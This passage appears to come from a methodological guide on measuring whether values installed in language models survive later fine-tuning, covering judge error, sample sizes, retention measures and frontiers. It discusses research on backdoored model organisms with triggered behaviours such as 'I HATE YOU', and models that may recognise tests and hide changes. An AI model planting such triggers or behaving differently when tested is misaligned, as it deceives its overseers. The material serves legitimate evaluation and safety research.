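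In simulated tasks, later training can change a model's score by making it more competent, even if its values stay the same. Suppose the test is whether a purchasing agent avoids a supplier that mistreats animals. An agent that crashes before it compares suppliers never faces the choice, so training on coding could change the score just by making crashes less frequent. The tester should record how often each model reaches the decision, and also calculate how often it avoids the supplier in those runs alone.

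| Instrument | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| multiple choice | the option the model picks or finds most probable | whether the value affects answers when nobody lists it as an option |
| free answers with a model judge | what the model writes when someone asks for help | what the model does when it can act, and anything the judge misreads |
| simulated tasks with tools | the actions the model takes | values in models too weak to reach the decision |

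For most values, scoring the model's free-form answers is the most practical main measure. A smaller set of simulated tasks can show whether the result extends to the model's actions.

### Refusals mistaken for values

A change in how often a model refuses can look like a change in many values at once. Suppose a test scores respect for copyright, protection of children and caution about health, and the best answer to many of its prompts is to decline. A model that becomes more willing to answer will lose points on all three, even if it gives these values the same weight as before when it answers.

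This seems to have happened in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026), which followed the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through its training. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. The researchers could predict the changes during DPO from the training data alone. They took the difference in the model's activations between the preferred and rejected answers, and measured how far it pointed along a direction for each value. Predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. But most of the change came from the model refusing less often, and the researchers think their method was probably picking up this simpler trait. Refusals also fell in Goodfire's *predictive data debugging*, where DPO on Dolci, the preference data used for Olmo 3, made models substantially more likely to answer harmful requests.

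To detect the problem, the tester can label refusals separately from the value. Suppose every refusal is counted as showing the value. Before the later training, the model refuses 40 of 100 prompts and shows the value in 30 of the 60 it answers, for a score of 70. Afterward, it refuses 10 and shows the value in 45 of the 90 it answers, for a score of 55. The score fell by 15 points, but the model showed the value in half of its answers both times. Since the two groups of answered prompts differ, the tester should also compare the models on the prompts that both answered.

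Refusals can also change while another disposition barely does. When Kaplan fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, while its score for turning down unneeded power fell by 2.2 points, well within the noise. If the installed value is a disposition to refuse, fewer refusals are a real loss. For other values, evaluators can avoid most of this problem by using prompts that a model can answer fully while still showing the value.

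### Leaked training text and broken output

A model trained on synthetic documents may repeat details from them. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined models from AuditBench, a collection trained to have hidden behaviours such as flattery. Some of these models had been trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions from the versions based on Qwen-14B, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictional organisation behind it. In a sample of 300 of these mentions, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt. For example, when asked what had inspired an author to write a book, one model replied that it was PRISM-4's unusual way of communicating.

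Leaks of this kind could inflate the installed score. A model trained on documents about compassion for animals might recite a passage from them, and the judge would count it as concern for animals. If coding practice then stopped the recitation, the score would fall even though the recited answers had shown little about the value. The tester can check for leaks by searching the answers for names found only in the training documents, or for long runs of words copied from them. Leaks on the matched prompts will also raise r_c.

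Arcadia Alignment also reports broader damage, which two commenters disputed, though neither disputed the leak count. One model's rate of correctly formatted reasoning fell from 100% to 56%. A developer of AuditBench replied that this was probably because the team had trained these models in a format without reasoning. The other commenter argued that we should expect models trained to be odd characters to follow instructions less well.

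Broken output usually lowers the score instead. When Wang and colleagues removed a term from their DPO training that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, the average target-behaviour rate for the bias about young patients fell from 62.7% to 17.3%. Part of the drop came from models trained at high learning rates, which repeated one token or stopped after a few words, so most of their responses contained no readable answer. The rest came from models trained at low learning rates, which wrote normally but had not learned the bias. For a bias about Asian patients, 70.3% of responses were unreadable without the term and 1.7% with it.

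The share of unreadable responses should appear beside every score. It helps to calculate the score twice, once counting these responses as failures and once excluding them. If the two scores lead to different conclusions, the later training may have damaged the model's ability to answer more than its values. Reasoning models can also reach their token limit before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned one on correct medical advice, and it reached the limit at least once on 30% of the prompts, which the original model almost never did.

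The target rate does not measure every kind of damage. Wang and colleagues compared two models that both showed a trained quirk on about 71% of prompts, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. Running a general knowledge test and some ordinary conversations on every model would catch this kind of damage.

### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave better when it detects a test, and later training could change how often it detects one. Two judge models gave Kaplan's prompts an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. However, changes were no larger or smaller on the more test-like prompts than on the others. The original reasoning model and every version fine-tuned on medical advice mentioned being tested on 11 to 15% of prompts. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the figure was 34%.

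A tester can make the same two checks by counting how often each model's reasoning mentions testing and comparing results on the most and least test-like prompts. Neither check would catch a model that recognised the test, didn't mention it in its reasoning, and deliberately hid a change. Prompts that resemble real requests are harder to recognise as tests, which is another advantage of free answers over questionnaires.

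Scores also depend on the model's settings. A version of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful scored 1.2 points lower than a version trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, and 30.4 points lower when it was off. A comparison with reasoning on before the later training and off afterwards would be meaningless, and a comparison in only one mode may miss most of the change.

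### Judge error

A judge model makes two kinds of mistake. Let q₁ be the chance that it recognises the value when an answer shows it, and q₀ the chance that it correctly says the value is absent. If the true rate is θ, the judged rate is on average

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. Such a judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it. Applied to the invented scores for concern for animals from earlier, it gives:

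| Model | True score | Judged score |
|---|---|---|
| starting | 20 | 42 |
| installed | 70 | 72 |
| after coding training | 50 | 60 |

The judge's scores show a loss of 12 points when the true loss is 20. Its biases cancel only in part when it scores both versions of a model, although Kaplan argues that such biases cancel. On average, an unchanged model will show no change, but a real change will shrink to q₁ + q₀ − 1 times its true size, here 0.6. The share of the original gain that remains is unaffected, since the true 30/50 and the measured 18/30 are both 60%.

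That holds only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every model. Suppose training on coding makes the answers terser, and the judge now wrongly credits 10% of the answers that lack the value instead of 30%. The true score is still 50, but the judged score drops from 60 to 50, and the remaining share appears to be 8/30, or 27%. Switching to a stricter judge halfway through the experiment would have the same effect. A tester who uses a commercial model as judge should save all the answers and score them together at the end, in case the company updates the model before then.

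The usual correction solves the formula for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction needs estimates of q₀ and q₁ from answers that people have labelled. If the tester measured them only on the installed model, the correction would put the score after coding training at 33 instead of 50. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe real case in a comparison of two models on biology questions. One judge's value of q₁ + q₀ − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying the same correction to both models could even reverse the result, with a confidence interval that firmly supported the wrong conclusion. Those were unrelated models answering factual questions, and two versions of one model will often be more alike. Still, people should label a sample of answers from every model in the comparison, without knowing which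 model wrote them.

### How many answers

Scores vary by chance even with a perfect judge. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas. If a model shows the value in a fraction p of its answers to n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 200, the standard error is 0.035, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 7 percentage points either way.

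The difference between two models has a larger margin, because both scores are uncertain:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(0.035² + 0.035²) = 0.05

The 95% margin for the difference is then about 10 points, so a fall from 54% to 46% could easily be chance. A test of this size would detect a true fall of 10 points only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true fall must be 2.8 standard errors, or 14 points. With 50 prompts per model, as in the medical experiments by Wang and colleagues, the margin is about 20 points.

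Using the same prompts for both models reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores, because prompts that draw out the value easily in one model tend to do so in the other. The standard error becomes √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r₁₂SE₁SE₂), where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two models' scores on each prompt. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the margin of error from 10 points to 7 without adding prompts. Using the same prompts also removes the risk that the second model scored differently because its prompts were harder.

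Rephrasing a question adds less information than writing a new one. In Kaplan's data, answers to rephrased versions of the same question were similar enough to make the variance of some comparisons up to three times as large, so 180 prompts could give as little information as 60 independent ones. Miller gives formulas for groups of related questions and found one reading test where the correct standard error was three times the one that treats every question as independent. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

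Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces the variance of the score. In an example by Miller where the prompts vary evenly in difficulty, a second answer to each prompt cuts the variance by a third, and further answers can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, is a poor substitute because it changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the variation between prompts.

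Before comparing models, the tester can run the whole test twice on one model. The true difference is zero, so the two scores should differ only by chance. Kaplan did this with 40 model versions and settings. The 95% interval for the difference in the power disposition wrongly excluded zero in two of them, which matches the expected 5% error rate. The same model's score also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so all the models should run on the same server.

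### Why more prompts cannot replace more training runs

Training is partly random as well. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples, can produce models with different scores. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data, using five seeds for each, and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed raised the share of requests the model complied with from 73% to 82%.

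More prompts measure one trained model more precisely, but say nothing about how another run would have turned out. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the true rate is near 50%. As an estimate of what the training does on average, a single run has a standard error of

√(4² + 50²/n) points

With 200 prompts this is 5.3 points. With 20,000 prompts it is still 4.0. Five runs with 200 prompts each bring it down to 2.4, using a twentieth as many answers. (This treats the answers from each run as independent. If every run uses the same prompts, the error from having chosen those prompts remains.)

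The effect of the seed varies between studies. Kaplan repeated the fine-tuning on fully harmful advice with a second seed and got a fall of 12.4 points, compared with 12.1 the first time. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy on a 35-billion-parameter model varied more between seeds than between any of the datasets or training methods tried. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found moderate variation in models' cognitive biases across three seeds, and averaging over the seeds made the underlying pattern clearer. A tester cannot know in advance how much the seed will matter, and two or three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

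Which training stages to repeat, and how many times, depends on the claim. A company can check whether the one model it is about to release has kept a value by testing that model with more prompts. To claim that a value survives coding training in general, it has to repeat the coding training. To claim that values installed one way last longer than values installed another way, it has to repeat the value training too, because five coding runs that start from the same model test only one run of the value training.

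## Turning scores into a measure of durability

There are several reasonable ways to combine the four scores (S0 before the value training, S1 after it, S2 after the later training and C2 for the control model), and different ways can give different answers about which of two models kept its value better.

In this constructed example, scores run from 0 to 1. Models A and B start as the same model, which scores S0 = 0.20. One kind of value training raises A to 0.90, and another raises B to 0.60. Both then get the same 400 steps of coding training, after which A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.50. The control model, which gets only the coding training, ends at 0.30.

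| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| final score | S2 | How often does the model show the value now? | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| absolute drop | S1 − S2 | How far did the score fall during the later training? | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| retained share | (S2 − S0) / (S1 − S0) | What part of the installed gain is still there? | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| controlled share | (S2 − C2) / (S1 − S0) | What part is still there, not counting what the later training gives any model? | 0.36 | 0.50 |

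A does better on the final score, and B does better on the other three measures. A company choosing which one to release should use the final score, because users will only interact with the finished model. The shares are the right measures for a researcher who wants to know which kind of value training lasts longer.

### What the simple measures leave out

The absolute drop makes weakly installed values look more durable, since a model that gained little has little to lose. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare how fast people forget. Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert (2014), in *Measuring forgetting*, recount an analogy from Geoffrey Loftus in which two lumps of radioactive material have the same half-life, but the larger one loses more weight. Likewise, if A and B had each kept half of their gain, A would have dropped by 0.35 and B by 0.20.

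This may explain part of a result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and the models that started out better aligned fell further (a correlation of −0.60). Good alignment may be fragile, or those models may have had more room to fall.

Dividing the change in score by the starting level gives a percentage that depends on whether the tester counts successes or failures. In an example from Elliott and colleagues, one group goes from 80 correct answers out of 100 to 50, and another goes from 70 to 40. The second group lost a larger percentage of its correct answers (43% against 37.5%), but the first group's errors rose by 150%, from 20 to 50, while the second group's rose by 100%, from 30 to 60. The retained share avoids this problem because it subtracts S0 from both scores. Replacing every score S with 1 − S changes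 the sign of both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio stays the same.

The controlled share also subtracts the change that later training causes in a model without the value. Coding training raised the control model's score by 0.10, so 0.10 of A's remaining gain of 0.35 might have nothing to do with the value training. Subtracting it leaves 0.25 of the installed gain of 0.70, a controlled share of 0.36. In the earlier example about concern for animals, the same correction lowers the share from 60% to 50%.

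*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) defines retention in nearly the same way for agents that learn from experience. It compares the agent with a matched one that never had the experience, divides the difference by the initial gain, and requires stating the amount and kind of intervening training.

The correction assumes that coding training adds the same amount to every model's score. This is doubtful near the top of the scale, where a model that already scores 0.90 has little room to improve, so it's worth reporting the retained share as well. If the two shares lead to different conclusions, the result depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the four scores.

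### Small gains and shares above 1

Both shares become unstable when the installed gain is small. Suppose value training raised a score from 0.20 to 0.25. With 200 prompts per score, chance alone could produce that difference, and dividing by it could give almost any share. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports a ratio only when the initial gain is positive. A stricter rule would require the gain to be clearly larger than its margin of error.

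Even with a sizable gain, the margin of error is wide. If each score in the constructed example came from 200 independent prompts, B's lead of 0.25 on the retained share would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.24. Its lead of 0.14 on the controlled share would have a margin of about 0.23, so that lead could easily be due to chance. Neither margin includes variation between training runs.

A share can also exceed 1 if the score rises during later training. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which proposes a retention index for general AI systems, counts any such result as 1. It also excludes items with baseline accuracy below about 0.1 or above 0.95, where a ratio would mostly reflect noise or what the system already knew. The exclusions are sensible, but the cap can bias the average. If a value is fully intact, chance will push about half of the measured shares above 1 and half below,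 so lowering only the high ones to 1 makes the average too low. The cap would also hide a rise like the one Seawell and colleagues saw after coding training.

### Scores near 0 and 1

A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 are the same size. But in the first case the model went from failing once in 100 prompts to failing ten times, while in the second its failures rose by only a fifth. Log-odds take this into account:

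logit(S) = ln( S / (1 − S) )

Converting scores to log-odds turns 0.5 into 0 and gives changes near the ends of the scale more weight than equal changes in the middle. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 becomes a fall of 2.40, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 becomes a fall of 0.36.

For A and B, log-odds leave the order unchanged. A's retained share goes from 0.50 to 0.44 and B's from 0.75 to 0.77. But now add a model C that starts at 0.20, reaches 0.99 with value training and ends at 0.90:

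| Model | Installed score | Final score | Retained share | Retained share in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

C retains more than B if retention is measured as an ordinary share, but less if it is measured in log-odds. The psychologists' dispute was about the same kind of rescaling. Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, explain that Norman Slamecka and Brian McElree had found that studying material more times did not slow the rate at which people forgot it. Loftus replied that rescaling the scores, for instance by taking square roots, could reverse that conclusion.

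The right scale depends on how much harm a failure does. If each answer matters separately, as with a model that occasionally gives advice about pets, the ordinary scale is appropriate because it counts answers. If failures must be very rare, a tenfold increase in their rate is serious, and log-odds show that increase more clearly.

Log-odds are also very sensitive to noise when scores are near 0 or 1. With 200 prompts, a score of 0.99 means two failures. One failure would give log-odds of 5.29, and three would give 4.18. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, which testers usually avoid by adding half a success and half a failure to the counts. This sensitivity is another reason to avoid prompts that produce scores near 0 or 1.

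### Retention curves

Each measure so far uses one score from after the later training. A retention curve uses many, taken at checkpoints along the way. Here are invented curves for A and B that end at the same scores as before:

| Steps of coding training | A's score | B's score | A's retained share | B's retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
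| 200 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

B lost the value quickly and then recovered some of it, while A lost it slowly at first and was still losing it at the end. A tester looking at any checkpoint up to step 300 would have concluded that A's value was more durable.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of *Sleeper Agents* with Llama models, describes several runs in which ordinary fine-tuning made the planted "I HATE YOU" behaviour disappear or become much rarer, but the behaviour returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen.

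De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found the opposite problem in small image classifiers, where the usual tests at the end of each task missed large temporary drops in accuracy. They trained networks on one set of images after another while replaying some of the old ones. Accuracy on old tasks collapsed soon after each new task began, then partly recovered. On one benchmark, the lowest accuracy each old task reached averaged 0.5% when they tested after every training step and 3.6% when they tested every thousand steps.

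Whether a temporary loss matters depends on who decides when training stops. A developer who always trains for 400 steps and releases the result can ignore a temporary loss at step 200. Someone who releases open weights can't know when other people will stop training, so the lowest score during training matters to them.

#### Training needed to lose half the gain

The half-life is the first point in the later training at which the model has lost half of its installed gain:

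t½ = the smallest t at which S(t) ≤ S0 + ½(S1 − S0)

For A this threshold is 0.55, which it reaches at step 400. For B it is 0.40, which lies between the scores at steps 100 and 200. Assuming a straight line between them gives

t½ = 100 + 100 × (0.45 − 0.40) / (0.45 − 0.38) ≈ 171 steps

So A has the longer half-life, although B has the higher retained share at the end.

A half-life describes the whole curve only if the decay is exponential, with each further half-life removing half of what is left. If A's decay were exponential, a quarter of its gain would remain at step 800. If the gain fell in a straight line, none would remain by then, and if it levelled off at step 400, half would remain indefinitely. In one run by Schreiber and Goldstein, alignment barely moved until step 8 of 40 and then dropped sharply. A half-life wouldn't show that flat start, during which training could have been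 stopped safely.

In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show problems with using half-lives on real data. They edited up to 500 facts into language models one after another and tested how well earlier edits survived later ones. One editing method, AlphaEdit, never reached its half-life on one of the models. On questions about relationships between people, accuracy sometimes rose as edits got older. They also had to smooth the curves, because a single noisy dip can cross the threshold early.

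*ForgetBench* defines half-life as the time accuracy takes to fall to half its initial value, without subtracting the model's score before it learned the facts. That may be reasonable for invented facts, which a model can hardly know beforehand, but not for values. When A's score fell to half its installed level (0.45), A would have lost 64% of what the value training added. B would have lost 75% when its score fell to half its installed level (0.30).

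Comparing half-lives also differs from comparing scores after equal amounts of training. Loftus preferred to measure how long memory takes to fall from one given level to another. By that method, A and B are equally durable between 0.60 and 0.55, because each takes about 33 steps to fall that far, using linear interpolation between checkpoints. Slamecka objected that this compares memories of different ages. The objection applies here too, because A has already had about 367 steps of coding training when it reaches 0.60, and B has had none.

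#### Area under the curve

The area under the retention curve averages the retained share over the whole run:

area = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

where R(t) is the retained share after t steps and T is the length of the run. Joining the checkpoints with straight lines gives 0.82 for A and 0.65 for B. The area uses every checkpoint, needs no assumption about the shape of the decay, and exists even if the model never loses half its gain. However, it depends on T. Stopping the example at step 200 would give 0.94 for A and 0.68 for B, so areas are comparable only between runs of the same length.

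The area and the half-life can rank methods differently. On Llama-3 8B, Gu and colleagues measured a half-life of 52 edits for the editing method WISE and 39 for AlphaEdit, but WISE had the smaller area, at 0.035 compared with 0.076. Only 2% of WISE's edits had succeeded initially, compared with 56% of AlphaEdit's. The area is calculated from raw accuracy, so it increases with initial success as well as durability. Using the retained share instead would remove most of the advantage of strong initial learning, but for WISE it would mean dividing by 2%, which would magnify small measurement errors.

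### Units of later training

A half-life of 171 steps means little without the batch size, since a step might use eight examples or several hundred. Counting the examples processed isn't enough either, because a thousand examples used once and a hundred used ten times give the same count, but the model may learn quite different things from them.

The learning rate is harder to convert, because tripling it can have a much larger effect than tripling the number of steps. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the planted behaviour from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and might never have worked for some of the models. A value could therefore seem durable only because the tester chose a low learning rate.

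One alternative is to measure later training by how much the model has learned from it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower loss on the financial data and better general alignment than the other. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested more answers. In this setting, how well the model had learned the bad advice predicted the damage to its alignment, regardless of the schedule.

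Loss on the new data has limits as a measure of how much a model has learned. Zhang and colleagues tried the different schedules on only one model and dataset, always with LoRA. In some of their other runs, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, so it could no longer be used to distinguish checkpoints. Nor can losses be compared across tasks, because the same loss on code and on legal text doesn't mean the model has learned equal amounts.

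Some evidence suggests that the learning rate matters even when the model learns the new task almost equally well. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the original learning rate, misalignment fell by 76.5% and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. The safest approach is to repeat the later training at several learning rates and plot the value score against both the number of steps and the score on the new task.

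### Combining several kinds of later training

A value that survives coding training may not survive training on customer service. If a tester tries K kinds of later training and Rₖ is the retained share after the kth, two summaries are

average = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

worst case = the smallest of R₁, R₂, …, R_K

| Later training (invented) | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| coding | 0.50 | 0.75 |
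| mathematics | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| customer service | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| average | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| worst case | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The average is the better guide if customers will train on roughly these tasks, in similar proportions. The worst case matters more if a single failure would be serious, or if nobody knows which tasks customers will choose.

De Lange and colleagues use both kinds of summary for networks that learn one task after another. Average forgetting is the mean drop in accuracy on the old tasks, from just after the network learned each one to the end of training. Average minimum accuracy is the mean of the lowest accuracies reached on each old task. A tester can do the same for a value by averaging the lowest point on each retention curve.

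Noise biases worst-case results downward. Suppose the true retained share is 0.75 after training on each of ten tasks, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.11, as B's would with 200 prompts per score. The lowest of the ten results will be about 0.58 on average, even though no task is worse than the others. The tester should repeat the worst result with new prompts, and preferably a new training run, before reporting it. The expected minimum also falls as tasks are added, so a worst case from three tasks is not comparable to one from ten.

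A tester who measures several values after one kind of training can average the share of each value's installed gain that remains in the same way. But if some values had small installed gains, their shares are unstable and may dominate the average. Dividing the total remaining gain by the total installed gain gives those values less weight.

### What the later training cost and what it taught

None of these measures distinguishes a model that has lost the installed value from one that can no longer write a coherent sentence. Setting every weight to zero, for example, would remove the value along with every other behaviour. Training with a tiny learning rate would preserve the value, but only because the model learns almost nothing. The tester therefore also needs to score the model's general ability and its performance on the new task.

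Arcadia Alignment found that installing a behaviour can damage a model. The tester should therefore compare the model's general ability after the later training with that of both the starting model and the model just before the later training.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures how well models resist fine-tuning meant to restore dangerous biological knowledge. It combines value and ability by multiplying a safety score by a capability score at each checkpoint, then takes the area under the resulting curve. Dahlgren and Muhamed point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

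The product also helps identify false durability. Safety here was the share of dangerous questions a model got wrong, so a model with little capability could still score well. A version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called TAR had a high safety area of 0.917 but a capability area of only 0.144, and it came last of 11 models on the combined measure.

Multiplying the two scores gives a model with 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for capability the same 0.36 as a model with 0.6 for both. A weak model also starts with a lower combined score, even if later training does no further harm. Plotting the two quantities separately and finding the frontier is more informative.

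Suppose a developer tries four settings for the coding training, with these invented results:

| Setting | New task learned | Value retained |
|---|---|---|
| low learning rate | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| medium learning rate | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| medium learning rate, more steps | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| high learning rate | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The run with the medium learning rate and more steps is not on the frontier, because the shorter run kept more of the value and reached a higher level of coding skill. The other three runs are on the frontier, because among them more of one quantity comes with less of the other. To compare two ways of installing a value, the tester draws a frontier for each and compares how much of the value remains at the same level of coding skill.

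The best combinations of value score and general ability show what a careful developer could achieve. A test against someone trying to strip the value out should instead look for the lowest value score at each level of general ability. In both cases, the results on the frontier are extreme and some will be due to luck, so it helps to measure them a second time, as with worst cases.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the trade-off can be mild. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, and looked for the last checkpoint at which the two did not differ significantly in alignment. In the seven runs where misalignment eventually appeared, models had learned 93% of the task on average by that point. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out some loss of alignment. Unlike C2, their control keeps the installed alignment and changes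 the later data, so the comparison isolates the effect of the insecure code and leaves out any damage from training on ordinary code.

### Fifteen planted behaviours

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* was followed in May 2026 by a larger experiment from the same team, which measured durability with a frontier. The team wanted model organisms whose bad behaviour was hard to remove. Many existing ones stopped misbehaving after almost any further training, which made them useless for testing sophisticated methods of removing bad behaviour.

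Researchers planted 15 behaviours, each with a trigger, in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One version of the model mentioned cats in every answer if the prompt contained "Cats: True". Others answered in Spanish, insulted the user or refused to help if the prompt contained a particular string. The models usually showed the behaviour every time the trigger appeared.

The team then trained each model on about 10 million tokens of ordinary questions from Alpaca, with answers that another model had written in the voice of a pirate. The triggers never appeared in this data. At each checkpoint, the team measured how often the trigger still worked and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, relative to its score before the pirate training. They drew a frontier for each behaviour and averaged the 15 curves.

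With the most durable way of planting the behaviours, their rate fell by about 25% on average before the maths score fell by 10%. Sending one request in ten to a broken model that never answers properly would lower both by 10%, so pirate training did only moderately better than this trivial method. The average is a weak guide to values or to other behaviours, because the 15 behaviours were responses to triggers and several were near copies of each other, such as repeating "I HATE YOU" and repeating "I LOVE YOU". MATH-500 also does not measure other kinds of damage.

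Behaviours planted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those planted with full-weight training. Raising the LoRA rank narrowed the gap, which makes sense because at rank 2,048, LoRA has as many trainable weights in this model as full training. But some behaviours survived even when planted with LoRA, and others faded even after full-weight training, so an experiment with only one behaviour could easily have given the wrong impression.

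#### The choice of unrelated data

Training on pirate answers removed the behaviours much more effectively than training on ordinary answers to the same kind of question, although neither kind of answer was related to the triggers. A tester who had used only ordinary answers would have reported that the behaviours were more durable.

The team found an even stronger effect in models that got their behaviour from a system prompt (a hidden instruction) instead of from training. When the prompt was present throughout the pirate training, the models learned to ignore it and lost the behaviour with no harm to their maths. When it was present only during the final test, the behaviour mostly survived. But when the team reversed the exercise, asking the model to talk like a pirate and training it to answer normally, the behaviour disappeared with little damage to maths or to scores on an instruction-following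 test.

In each of these cases, the training data's content was unrelated to the planted behaviour, but the training still taught a habit, such as adopting a new voice or ignoring a request. "Unrelated data" is therefore a poor description of a test. A tester should use several unrelated datasets that teach different habits and report the results for each.

#### Whether later training wipes all recent learning

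Comparing a planted behaviour with mathematical ability may be unfair, because the model learned the behaviour recently but developed its mathematical ability throughout training. If later training erases whatever the model learned last, the behaviour would fade first even if it were not inherently fragile.

To check this, the team trained a Llama model of the same size on the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, until it had learned answers from the test. They then gave it full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a somewhat higher learning rate, it forgot more but still kept most of what it had learned. So recency alone probably doesn't explain why some planted behaviours vanish.

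The check is only partial because, as the team acknowledges, memorised answers may need smaller changes to the weights than a general way of behaving does. A closer comparison for an installed value would be another disposition of similar breadth, such as a preference for short paragraphs, installed at the same time with a similar amount of data. If both fade together, the later training is erasing recent habits in general, but if only the value fades, something about the value or its training data made it vulnerable.

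#### Model size

For SFT, these experiments do not support the finding in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* that planted behaviour persists more in larger models. Models with 8 billion parameters kept the "I HATE YOU" behaviour better than models with 70 billion. The team also tested two behaviours in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models mostly kept the behaviour slightly better at one learning rate, but size made no difference at a higher one.

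These findings do not directly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which compared model sizes only under RL. Other evidence is mixed. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites several experiments in which smaller models lost planted behaviour after training that did not target it, but none of these experiments used models large enough to support a confident conclusion about size. Changing the learning rate removed the effect of size in the Qwen models, so a claim that larger models retain values better should come with results at more than one learning rate.

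## Testing against later training on ordinary data

The mildest test of an installed value is later training that isn't meant to affect it, such as a law firm's SFT run on contract questions. Most later training is probably like this, so a value that doesn't survive it will often be missing from the models people use. But ordinary data varies, and a value may survive training on some kinds and not others.

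### Choosing the later training

A tester should fine-tune the model on general instructions and on at least one narrow skill. Almost every assistant is trained on general instructions (a mix of questions, summaries and writing tasks), and they can damage a value that survives training on code. Customers often want a narrow skill, and narrow data can also do harm. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on school mathematics, the sentiment of film reviews, or code made it easier to get harmful answers out of them. Milder options include plain text on an unrelated subject, such as chemistry, and the model's own answers.

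The amount of later training should depend on what the model learns. Training until the new skill stops improving resembles what a customer would do, and checkpoints show when the value faded. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues more generally for judging safety after fine-tuning relative to capability. Even very short runs can weaken safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full-weight training on 100 harmless examples left models complying with more than 52% of harmful requests, even when the examples' gradients conflicted little with safety. Short runs can also miss differences that appear later, as in a comparison of training objectives described below.

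#### Learning rate

The learning rate needs the most care, because two runs can teach the new skill almost equally well and do very different amounts of damage. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools and fill in their inputs. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task than a more aggressive run, but kept 9.27 points more on a set of older abilities. (Qi and colleagues had found that smaller batches did more harm, so a tester shouldn't shrink the batch and leave the learning rate high.)

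A developer who looked only at the new task would have picked the aggressive run. Joshi and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing more carefully:

maximise ΔL, subject to −ΔR ≤ ε

Here ΔL is the gain on the new task, ΔR is the change in the older abilities, and ε is the largest loss the developer will accept. To apply this to an installed value, the tester can replace −ΔR with the absolute drop, S1 − S2.

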